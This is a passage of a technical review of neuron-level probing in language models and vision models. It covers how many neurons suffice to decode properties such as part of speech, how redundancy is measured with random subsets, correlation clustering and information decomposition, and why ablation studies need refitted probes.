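
Durrani and colleagues ran the same four tasks on BERT, XLNet, ELMo (an earlier language model that uses a recurrent network) and T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo. Each cell below gives the minimal set for a margin of 0.5 points, then for 2 points.

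| Task | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | T-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 / 250 | 400 / 250 | 430 / 215 | 368 / 153 |
| Semantic tags | 400 / 250 | 400 / 400 | 716 / 286 | 307 / 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 / 600 | 1,000 / 600 | 860 / 430 | 983 / 614 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 / 698 | 1,500 / 734 | 2,365 / 716 | 1,014 / 675 |

In all four models, the two syntactic tasks take more neurons than the two word-level ones, and CCG supertags take the most. This supports the claim better than the earlier counts do, but Durrani and colleagues chose the probes' penalties separately for each task. For BERT, the L1 penalty was 0.001 for part of speech and semantic tags and 0.00001 for CCG supertags. A stronger L1 penalty concentrates a probe's weight on fewer neurons, so it could produce a smaller set by itself.

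The frozen probe for CCG supertags scored 71.1% with only a random fifth of BERT's neurons, close to its 75.1% with the top fifth. The part-of-speech probe scored 28.5% with a random fifth and 90.2% with the top fifth. Durrani and colleagues attribute the high random score for supertags to redundancy in complex tasks. But a weakly penalized probe would show the same pattern, because it spreads its weight over many neurons, so a random fifth keeps a fair share of that weight.

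### Ten neurons in a fine-tuned model

Dalvi and colleagues (2020) found that much smaller sets of neurons were enough for seven sentence-level tasks. BERT needed only 10 neurons to detect whether two questions on Quora mean the same thing. They suggest that word-level tasks need more capacity because the model must store knowledge about every word, whereas it condenses a sentence into a few high-level features.

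However, the two groups of tasks used different models. For the word-level tasks, Dalvi and colleagues probed the original pretrained models. For the sentence tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on the task, then probed the vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until a simple classifier can predict the answer from that vector. A count of 10 neurons therefore mostly reflects how strongly fine-tuning encoded the answer in that vector, and can't be compared with the 290 for part of speech, which came from a model not trained on part-of-speech labels. Most of the sentence tasks also have only two possible answers.

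The sentence counts closely follow the amount of training data:

| Sentence task | Training examples | BERT set | XLNet set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 392,702 | 30 | 90 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 363,846 | 10 | 20 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 104,743 | 40 | 20 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,349 | 30 | 70 |
| Similarity score (STS-B) | 5,749 | 290 | 300 |
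| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,668 | 190 | 170 |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 2,490 | 320 | 400 |

Every task with more than 67,000 training examples needs at most 90 neurons, and every task with fewer than 6,000 needs at least 170. Training set size explains these counts better than difficulty does. MNLI and RTE both involve deciding whether one text follows from another, yet BERT needs 30 neurons for MNLI and 320 for RTE. More examples give fine-tuning more chance to encode the answer clearly, and they also help the probe find it. The RTE count is the least reliable because the test set has only 277 examples, and the 3% allowance amounts to about six of them.

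### Labels that take few neurons

A minimal set of neurons for part of speech has to distinguish 44 tags, and some tags need far fewer neurons than others. In their translation study, Dalvi and colleagues (2018) compared open word classes, which readily gain new members, with closed ones, which rarely do. For each label, they counted the top neurons that together held 25% of the probe's absolute weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen neurons. Question adverbs such as "where" and the mark at the end of a sentence each took fewer than ten, and month names took only a couple.

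Nobody retrained a probe on only these neurons to test whether they were enough, so the sets are not known to be minimal. The count also rises when a probe spreads its weight across nearly identical neurons, so "several dozen" may include many neurons that a probe doesn't need.

Vocabulary size could explain much of the contrast between months and nouns. There are only 12 months, so a neuron can identify that label by responding to a handful of words, without representing any grammatical category. Nouns are too numerous to identify this way. One neuron in the translation model did roughly this for months. The ten words that activated it most strongly were nine month names and "presidential".

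Durrani and colleagues found a similar contrast in their four models, with few neurons for interjections and the word "to" and many for plural proper nouns. They also found that XLNet used fewer neurons per label than the other models, but about the same number in total for part of speech. Its labels must therefore share fewer neurons. In a set of 400 neurons, more are shared by several tags in BERT than in XLNet.

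The neurons selected for part of speech came mostly from lower layers and those for CCG supertags from higher ones, except in BERT, where every layer contributed.

### Single attributes in 36 languages

Studies that examine one grammatical attribute at a time report smaller counts. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed for attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages, using the 768 neurons of multilingual BERT's final layer. On average, about 35 neurons were enough. FastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, needed about 10.

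They had no fixed margin, and judged "enough" by where the curve of information against set size flattened. Their measure was normalized mutual information,

[H(V) − H(V | h)] / H(V)

where V is the attribute's value, h is the activations of the chosen neurons, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the neurons remove. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred it to accuracy because of cases like Latin, where their probe's accuracy of just over 65% looked respectable. Always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the mutual information was roughly zero.

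With two neurons, fastText reached 0.306 on this scale, about twice BERT's figure. With 50, the gap was only 0.053. BERT's information about these attributes is therefore spread across more neurons than fastText's, but 50 BERT neurons are nearly as informative as 50 fastText neurons.

The count of 35 may be too low. The Gaussian probe fits some neurons badly, so its curve can flatten even when additional neurons carry more information. The search also stopped at 50 neurons, so it could not have found a minimal set of 200. But accuracy with 50 neurons was close to accuracy with all 768, so any missing information had little effect on the predicted labels.

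Comparisons between languages can also reflect other differences. Applying the 97% rule to the refitted accuracies in Dalvi and colleagues' translation study gives between 300 and 400 neurons for English part of speech, out of about 2,000, and at most 200 for German. But the German model was trained on different texts, and German has its own tag set.

### MLP units, model size and depth

The counts so far are for layer outputs in models from 2018 to 2020. Gurnee and colleagues instead studied MLP units in the Pythia models, and measured how well a probe does at each size from 256 units down to one. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For each model, they kept the score from the best layer.

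On average, larger models needed fewer units for a given score, but the trend varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few units as models grew. Part of speech and compound words changed little between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest units.

Gurnee and colleagues propose that model size affects the number of neurons needed in two opposing ways. A larger model can dedicate a neuron to a rarer property, which lowers the number. It can also split a broad property into narrower ones, which raises it. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting.

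In early layers, many properties appeared as combinations of neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to much else, but their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination Gurnee and colleagues observed. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one broad context, such as French text or code in a particular programming language. A study of early layers will therefore tend to report larger sets of neurons for some properties than a study of middle layers.

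A property can also require several units because of how the researcher defined it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A model could represent this with one unit for being alive, one for gender and one for soccer. The minimal set would then have three units, none of which duplicates another.

More recently, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured sufficiency in Llama 3.1 8B as it ran, instead of with a probe. They ranked MLP units by their estimated effect on subject-verb agreement, then replaced the activations of all units outside a set chosen from this ranking with averages. Keeping about 200 units preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, averaged over four kinds of sentence.

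Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 units isn't directly comparable to the 290 neurons for part of speech in BERT, because it concerns a single grammatical choice and the model's own output. It also doesn't show that Llama needs more units than pythia-1b, because Yao and colleagues left every other unit working when they swapped 18 units and an attention head. Arora and colleagues count a unit separately at each position in the sentence, so the 200 may correspond to fewer distinct units.

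### Why the number moves

The margin has the most obvious effect on set size. Durrani and colleagues' set for CCG supertags in BERT shrinks from 1,500 neurons to 698 when the margin widens from 0.5 points to 2. The last half-point of accuracy often takes hundreds of neurons because each late addition contributes so little. That half-point can also be smaller than the variation between runs. Dalvi and colleagues (2020) report BERT's full-set accuracy for part of speech as 95.7% in one experiment and 95.2% in another. Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against set size lets readers apply any margin.

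Training data affects both the accuracy of the full-set probe and the number of neurons needed to match it. For the same task and model, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) found a set of 330 neurons, but they used a looser margin and had far less data. Durrani and colleagues trained on 39,101 sentences, which at about 24 words each is roughly six times as many words. Their full-set accuracy was 92.2%, against 89.9% for Dalvi and colleagues. With few examples, a probe can't estimate the weight of a weakly informative neuron well, and adding that neuron may lower accuracy. With more examples, the neuron starts to help, so a larger set is needed to match the full-set probe. The two studies also used different penalties, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from data alone.

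The probe matters because some of its accuracy on the full set of neurons may come from memorizing words. Durrani and colleagues tested this with the same kind of control task as Antverg and Belinkov, in which each word type gets a random label. On BERT, the part-of-speech probe got about 82% of these labels right with all 9,984 neurons. With the 400 selected neurons it got about 64%, while its accuracy on real tags hardly changed. Some of the neurons outside a minimal set may therefore help the probe memorize words but add little information about grammar.

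Some probes also perform poorly on small sets of neurons. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* tests subsets by setting all other inputs to zero. A probe trained on all 768 inputs may do poorly when most are zero, so the paper compares probes on 100 subsets at each of five sizes, from 10 neurons to 500.

The number of neurons needed can also depend on whether the probe is linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers a model that stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. Classical results show that a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if the decoder may be nonlinear. The paper proves separate bounds for the case where a linear probe must be able to read every feature. Even then, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.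 This result concerns storing many features together, so neurons outside the minimal set for one property may be heavily used for others.

The number of neurons needed also depends on which layers the researcher pools. Adding layers can't increase the size of the smallest set that reaches a given accuracy, because every set from the smaller pool is still available. But the ranking used to select neurons may fail to find that set. Dalvi and colleagues (2020) selected 690 neurons from all 13 layers of XLNet that predicted CCG supertags with 89.8% accuracy. They also found 300 neurons that reached 89.5% using only the embedding layer and the next two, after removing near-copies.

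Pooling has an even larger effect on percentages. BERT's 290 neurons for part of speech are 2.9% of the neurons in all 13 layers, which makes 97% surplus. A similar search in its lowest three layers found 300 out of 2,304, which makes 87% surplus. The two sets are almost the same size, so the percentages differ mostly because the second search covered fewer neurons.

### Rotating the axes

The count depends on the coordinate axes, even when the margin, data, probe and pool are all fixed. Let y again be +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Neuron a is y plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and neuron b is only independent noise of the same size. A probe on both neurons has an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%. Neuron a alone gives the same accuracy and neuron b alone gives 50%, so the minimal set is one neuron.

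Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which replaces the two neurons with

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Each new neuron contains y/√2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two noises are still independent. Either neuron alone has an accuracy of Φ(√2), or 92.1%. A probe on both can recover a exactly, as (u + v)/√2, so its accuracy is again 97.7%. With a margin of three points, the minimal set is now two neurons. If the next weight matrix reverses the rotation, the rest of the network computes the same output as before.

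| Rotation | First neuron alone | Second neuron alone | Both | Minimal set, three-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 50.0% | 97.7% | 1 |
| 30° | 95.8% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 1 |
| 45° | 92.1% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 2 |

The rotation also changes the effect of removing a neuron. If a is removed, a probe refitted on b performs at chance, but if u is removed, a probe refitted on v still gets 92.1%. The property looks localized on the original axes and partly duplicated on the rotated ones, though both pairs contain the same information.

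The effect of rotation grows with the size of the layer. Suppose one neuron in a 768-neuron layer encodes grammatical number and the rest are noise. After a rotation that spreads the signal evenly, a probe on k neurons has an accuracy of Φ(2√(k/768)), so it needs about 500 neurons, instead of one, to come within three points of the full-set accuracy.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the sets for subject-verb agreement were about 100 times larger when they described the MLP blocks by their output dimensions instead of their units. The matrix between the two reduces the number of entries in the vector as well as rotating it, but the output is still computed entirely from the units. Arora and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear function acting on each unit explains the difference.

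The minimal sets for BERT and XLNet all consist of output dimensions, whose axes are less clearly natural. Counting directions instead of neurons avoids this problem. In every row of the rotation table, the best probe uses a single direction in the plane, and the angle changes only how many neurons that direction involves.

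## Measuring what the other neurons still hold

BERT's minimal set for part of speech contains 290 neurons, which leaves 9,694 outside it. The set could be this size whether all of the others also carry part-of-speech information or none do, so researchers have to train probes on them to find out.

### Three tests

A refitted probe can use every neuron outside the minimal set, a random subset of the layer, or only the lowest-ranked neurons. Three toy layers of 100 neurons each show that these tests can give different results. The first is the earlier layer of 100 noisy copies of grammatical number. The second has eight such copies and 92 neurons of noise, and the third has four copies and 96 neurons of noise. In all three, the top four neurons predict number with 97.7% accuracy. The table shows a refitted probe's accuracy on other subsets, assuming the ranking puts every copy ahead of the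 noise.

| Layer | All but the top four | 20 random neurons, on average | Lowest-ranked 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 copies, 92 noise | 97.7% | 83.7% | 50% |
| 4 copies, 96 noise | 50% | 71.9% | 50% |

Testing all the neurons outside the set is the most direct way to check whether the set is redundant. In the second layer, those neurons score 97.7%, which shows that other neurons also carry number but doesn't show that only four of the 96 do. The lowest-ranked half performs at chance in this layer, so much of the layer is irrelevant to number.

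Testing random subsets of neurons shows how common copies of the information are in a layer. About one in six subsets of the second layer contains no copy, so accuracy varies widely from draw to draw. In the first layer, every draw gives the same result. The spread across draws is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

One can also repeat the search on the leftover neurons until no sufficient set remains. With sets of four neurons, this finds 25 separate sets in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third.

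### When the probe learns the labels itself

A linear probe that predicts 44 part-of-speech tags from BERT's 9,694 leftover neurons has about 427,000 weights. With that many, it could memorize the usual tag of each word in its training data, even if the neurons held no information about grammar beyond the word's identity.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control tasks that Antverg and Belinkov later used. These tasks can detect such memorization. As Voita and Titov (2020) explain in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, each word type keeps the same random label in every context, so no grammatical pattern predicts the labels and the probe has to learn them itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. According to the survey *Understanding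 AI from the Inside* (2026), if selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe used the property or something spurious.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes on part of speech, with similar accuracy. On the harder task of predicting which words depend on which, MLP probes were more accurate, and changes to their design could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain such probes, but it often failed to make them more selective.

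Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Each word has a fixed random label, so a probe can learn the labels more easily from activations that clearly identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that prompts the language model for the labels instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task for part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

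Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time. The best model for such a task memorizes the words it has seen and guesses the most frequent tag for the rest.

Low selectivity on leftover neurons therefore doesn't prove that they lack grammatical information, since they may carry both grammar and word identity. It also helps to score the probe only on words whose tags depend on context, because memorizing the word is not enough to predict its tag.

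The control also has to account for any shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

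### Syntax in the lowest-ranked neurons

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of top, random and bottom neurons in language models. It studies constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, using English sentences with hand-annotated syntax trees. In its chunking task, the probe decides whether each word begins a phrase, lies inside one, ends one or forms one by itself. In a more detailed version, the probe also identifies the type of phrase. With all of RoBERTa's neurons, the probe reached 95.9% accuracy on the simple version and 90.7% on the detailed one.

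Arps and colleagues then ranked the neurons by the weights of an elastic-net probe and trained new probes on the top, bottom or a random N% of them. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three selections, and 20–30% of the neurons were enough to match the full set. This is evidence of redundancy even if the ranking was poor. The top 30% and the bottom 30% have no neurons in common, so at least two separate groups each carry the information. But if the pool is all 13 layers, 20% is about 2,000 neurons, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred random neurons would do as well.

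Memorization is a concern here too, because the probe that used all the neurons also learned 79% of the random labels on the simple task (a selectivity of 16.9 points). A copy of BERT with its original input embeddings but random transformer weights scored 27.3 points lower on the simple task and 38.7 points lower on the detailed one, which is stronger evidence that the model learned syntax. These comparisons are for probes that used all the neurons, so they don't show how much of the bottom neurons' accuracy comes from memorizing words.

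To separate syntax from meaning, Arps and colleagues also replaced up to two-thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context. The sentences became nonsense, but a probe trained and tested on them still reached 90.2% on the simple task. Only 20.7% of the neurons ranked in the top tenth for the original text were also in the top tenth for the most heavily altered text, compared with 10% expected by chance. They interpret this low overlap as a sign that different neurons capture syntax and meaning, but redundancy could also explain it, as with the Spanish and French rankings. Comparing rankings from two separate samples of the original text would show how much overlap to expect when the meaning stays intact.

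### Diffused redundancy

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, turned the random-subset test into a score. They call redundancy diffused when almost any random subset above a certain size does about as well as the whole layer. All their experiments are on vision models, so their findings are hypotheses for language models. The score is

DR(g, T, δ) = 1 − f*/|g|

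where f* is the smallest subset size f for which

(1/|M_f|) Σ T(m ⊙ g)/T(g) ≥ δ, summed over all m in M_f

Here g is the layer's activations and |g| is the number of neurons. Each m marks one subset of f neurons, M_f is the collection of all such subsets, and m ⊙ g keeps only the marked neurons. T is the test accuracy of a linear probe trained on the neurons that are kept, and δ is the share of full-set accuracy that the subsets must reach on average. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the neurons can be removed and the remaining 10% will still reach that share on average. There are too many subsets to test them all, so Nanda and colleagues chose a few sizes and drew five random subsets of each size.

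The comparison below uses existing models trained on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their next-to-last layer was probed on other image sets, including CIFAR10 (10 classes) and Flowers (102 classes). The table uses δ = 0.9, and the numbers of neurons kept are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 score | Neurons kept | Flowers score | Neurons kept |
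|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 115 | 0.50 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 102 | 0.50 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 205 | 0.20 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 102 | 0.50 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 205 | 0.80 | 819 |

On CIFAR10, the score mostly reflects the width of the layer, since every model needs about 100 to 200 neurons. ResNet50 needs eight times as many neurons on Flowers as on CIFAR10, so redundancy depends on the task as well as the layer.

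The score averages over subsets, so a high value doesn't guarantee that nearly every subset works. The toy layer with eight copies scores at least 0.8 for δ = 0.8, although one in six of its random subsets of 20 neurons gives only chance accuracy. Nanda and colleagues support their claim with the small variation between draws. The score also ignores chance accuracy. For a property with two equally common values, a probe with no neurons gets 50%, so a δ of 0.5 would be meaningless.

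To find out why random subsets work, Nanda and colleagues compared k random neurons with two other ways of reducing a layer to k numbers:

- Principal components are the k directions along which the activations vary most. They did better than random neurons when k was below about 20% of the layer, but the two were about level above that. A large enough random subset therefore captures roughly as much of the variation as k numbers can.
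- A random projection multiplies the activations by a matrix of random numbers, so each of the k results mixes all the neurons. Probes on these mixtures did significantly worse than probes on random neurons. If the layer's axes were arbitrary, the two should have done about equally well, so the result suggests that individual neurons are meaningful units in these models.

Models trained on a larger set of images had more redundancy, as did models trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead them. Narrowing the layer reduced redundancy, and a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer needed over 90% of them. Dropout had almost no effect at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, although it seemed likely to increase redundancy because it forces a network to work with random neurons missing. A penalty on correlated activations also had almost no effect. Nanda and colleagues conjecture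 that diffused redundancy arises naturally in any sufficiently wide layer.

Using only a subset of neurons lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. Nanda and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient and found that a few classes accounted for most of the loss. If the same happens in language models, a subset could keep its overall part-of-speech accuracy while failing on a rare tag, so tests of leftover neurons should report accuracy for each label.

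Text embeddings also provide some evidence of redundancy. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector for search or classification. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of an embedding's dimensions does little harm. But models differ greatly. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that two models barely lost accuracy on classification with only eight dimensions, or 0.2% of the total. An older model, E5-large, lost about 13 points with 128 dimensions, or 12.5%. Removing dimensions harmed search more than classification. These tasks concern whole texts, so the results don't directly show how many neurons carry tense or number.

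### Grouping neurons by correlation

Dalvi and colleagues (2020) also looked for redundancy without using labels to choose the neurons. Their method, correlation clustering, works as follows:

1. Record the activations of all 9,984 neurons on a set of words.
2. Compute the correlation r between every pair of neurons.
3. Define the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|, which is zero if they always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions.
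4. Merge the closest clusters of neurons, measuring the distance between two clusters as the average over their pairs, until no two clusters are closer than a threshold.
5. Keep one random neuron from each cluster and train a probe on those.

At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 85% of BERT's neurons with almost no change in average accuracy over 11 tasks. The published figure for XLNet is 92%, but that is an average over only the four word-level tasks. Over all 11 tasks, XLNet's figure is also about 85%, and BERT's figure for the word-level tasks is also 92%. The numbers therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that XLNet has more of this kind of redundancy than BERT.

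| Threshold | Average \|r\| needed to merge | Neurons kept in BERT, part of speech | Accuracy | Neurons kept, average of 11 tasks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | – | 9,984 | 95.7% | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6,841 | 95.4% | 8,072 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,556 | 96.2% | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 792 | 96.2% | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 443 | 95.6% | 659 | 72.5% |

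Most of the 85% of neurons that are removed are not near-copies of those that remain. A threshold of 0.1, which groups only very similar neurons, removes 19% of neurons on average. At 0.7, clusters can merge when their neurons have an average correlation of 0.3, and at that correlation, one neuron predicts only 9% of another's variance.

The accuracy comparison also favors the clustering method. CCG supertagging accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.6% when clustering cut the neurons to 792, probably because the probe on the full set had too many weights for its training data. A better test would compare these 792 neurons with 792 chosen at random from the full set. The random ones might do nearly as well, given how well random neurons did in the constituency study.

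At a threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. Much of this similarity may arise because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so a dimension's value partly carries over to the same dimension in the next layer. The number of clusters for part of speech, 792, is close to the number of dimensions in a single layer, 768, as one would expect if many clusters followed one dimension through the network. Pooling all the layers would then count the same signal up to 13 times.

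### What pairwise correlation misses

Correlation clustering compares neurons by their whole activations, and most of the variation in those may be unrelated to the property under study. In the toy layer of 100 noisy copies, any two neurons have a correlation of 0.5 and so a distance of 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 keeps all 100 neurons, although four are enough to predict number. A threshold of 0.7 merges them into one cluster and keeps only one neuron, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 84.1%.

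Neurons can also be similar without being interchangeable. In the earlier example, one neuron is y plus noise n and the other is n alone. Their correlation is 0.71, so even a threshold of 0.3 puts them in the same cluster. Keeping only one of them lowers accuracy from 100% to 84.1% if it is the first neuron, or to 50% if it is the second.

The opposite error occurs when a neuron is redundant given a group of other neurons but not given any single one. If a neuron is the sum of 25 independent neurons with equal variance, it adds no information to theirs, but its correlation with each is only 0.2. Its distance from each is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps it.

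The exclusive-or gives an even clearer case. Suppose neurons a and b form an exclusive-or pair for grammatical number, and a third neuron c is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. No two of these neurons are correlated, so clustering finds no redundancy. Yet the noun's number can be read either from c alone or from a and b together.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, developed a framework for such cases, called partial information decomposition. It starts from mutual information, I, which measures in bits how much the neurons reduce uncertainty about the property. For a property V and two neurons N₁ and N₂, it divides the total into four parts:

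I(V; N₁, N₂) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic

I(V; N₁) = unique₁ + redundant

I(V; N₂) = unique₂ + redundant

Unique information about a property is available from only one of two neurons, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from both together. For a property with two equally common values, the information is entirely unique if one neuron copies the property and the other is unrelated to it, and entirely redundant if both copy it. It is entirely synergistic if the property is the exclusive-or of the two neurons and neither neuron alone gives any information about it.

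| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Information from each alone | From both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the property | Constant | 1 bit, 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |
| Copy of the property | Copy of the property | 1 bit, 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| One half of an exclusive-or | The other half | 0 bits, 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

Mixed cases are harder because the three equations have four unknowns. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first leaves synergistic minus redundant information. A result of zero could mean that the neurons have neither kind or equal amounts of both.

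A definition of redundancy supplies the missing equation. For each value of the property, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two neurons provide about it, then average over the values. This definition is debatable because two neurons can provide the same amount of information without providing the same information. Suppose that past, present and future tense are equally common, and that one neuron is active only for the past and another only for the future. The definition gives 0.585 bits of redundant information, a third of a bit unique to each neuron, and a third of a bit of synergy. But when the tense is present, the first neuron rules out the past and the second rules out the future, and the definition counts this information as redundant. Other researchers have proposed alternative definitions, so any figure for redundancy in bits has to come with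 the definition used.

### How many neurons must be read together

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used this framework to ask how many neurons one must read together, on average, to obtain a piece of information. They divide the information in a layer into "atoms", one for each possible combination of sources. In the example with a, b and c, the information about number belongs to the atom available from c alone or from a and b together. The smallest group that provides an atom determines its degree of synergy, m, which is 1 here because c is enough. Representational complexity is the average

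C = (1/I) Σ Π(α) m(α)

where Π(α) is the amount of information in atom α and I is the total. If every piece of information is available from some single neuron, C is 1. Ehrlich and colleagues calculated 1.89 for the exclusive-or of two neurons with eight activation levels each. The figure is slightly below 2 because of their definition of redundancy, which counts the possibilities that the neurons jointly rule out. For 16 labels written in binary across four neurons, C is only 1.67. Identifying the label requires all four, but fewer neurons provide part of the information, such as whether the label is odd or even.

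Complexity (C) doesn't measure how many copies of the same information a layer holds. C is 1 whether a layer has one perfect copy of grammatical number or 100. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest also measuring the average number of alternative sources for each piece of information, which would come closer to redundancy. That average would be 1 for the layer with one copy and 100 for the layer with 100. They leave studying this measure to future work.

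They computed C for small image classifiers with layers of five neurons. They limited each neuron to a few activation levels because, with continuous activations, the mutual information is either infinite or the same for every layer. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, C fell during training and from each layer to the next. It also ended close to 1 in a network that classified photographs. So by the end of training, single neurons provided most of the information about the label.

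Applying this to a language model is impractical because the number of atoms grows too fast. Two neurons have four atoms, five have 7,579 and six have over 7.8 million. Analysing only a random sample of five neurons misses any information that requires six or more, and it may classify information as synergistic when a neuron outside the sample provides it alone.

Ehrlich and colleagues prefer to combine neurons into groups and treat each group as one source. If each group has d neurons, the true complexity is between one and d times the value measured for the groups. Dividing a 768-neuron layer into five groups gives about 154 neurons per group, so a result of 1 would mean only that the true value is between 1 and about 154. For layers of that size, refitting probes on different subsets of neurons remains the practical way to test for redundancy, and nonlinear probes can detect some of the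 synergy that linear ones miss.

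## Checking whether an ablation removed the information

Researchers who ablate neurons often don't refit the probe afterwards. They delete whatever a probe was using, find that the probe or the model gets worse, and conclude that the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-neuron example in which that conclusion is wrong. Both neurons hold y, the noun's number, exactly, so the activation vector is h = (y, y), and the probe puts all its weight on the first neuron. Setting that neuron to zero leaves (0, y). As in the layer of noisy copies, the frozen probe's accuracy drops to 50%, while a refitted probe still scores 100%.

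Testing the running model can mislead in the same way, because its later layers are as fixed as a frozen probe. If they read grammatical number from the ablated neuron, the model gets verb agreement wrong even though the layer still contains number. The model can also depend completely on number and still get agreement right, if its later layers read number from the intact neuron. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the property.

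If a frozen probe keeps its accuracy after an ablation, the property must still be decodable from what is left. The probe needs refitting only if its accuracy falls, because that result is ambiguous.

### Deleting a direction instead of a neuron

Jiang and many others delete directions rather than neurons. A direction is a fixed weighting of all the neurons in a layer, and a linear probe for a two-valued property depends on the activations through just one such weighting. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the activation vector without that direction is

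h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Deleting a neuron is the special case in which ŵ has a single nonzero entry.

Deleting a single direction can remove the copies held by many neurons. A probe that weighted the two neurons in the example equally would have ŵ = (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that direction would turn (y, y) into (0, 0). The best probe for the layer of 100 noisy copies described earlier also weights all the neurons equally. Deleting its direction subtracts the layer's average from every neuron, which removes y from all of them. The layer therefore holds number in a single direction, even though it is highly redundant across neurons.

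A real probe never matches that direction exactly, and redundancy makes small errors matter. Along the ideal direction, the signal in this layer is √100, or 10, standard deviations of the noise. If the fitted direction is 10 degrees off, the probe's accuracy is still effectively 100%, but deleting its direction leaves a signal of 10 sin 10°, or 1.74 standard deviations. A refitted probe then reaches an accuracy of Φ(1.74), or 95.9%. With more copies, the signal is stronger and the same error leaves more of it behind.

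### Refitted probes after one deletion

Jiang measured how much survives such a deletion on three synthetic tasks in which the right answer is known after every symbol:

- In the parity task, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the label is which of the six possible orders they are now in.
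- In the bracket task, the label is how many brackets are open at that point, from 0 to 10.

The main experiments used five kinds of small network: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each network had four layers of 128 neurons. Jiang trained each kind on each task with four random seeds, for a total of 60 models.

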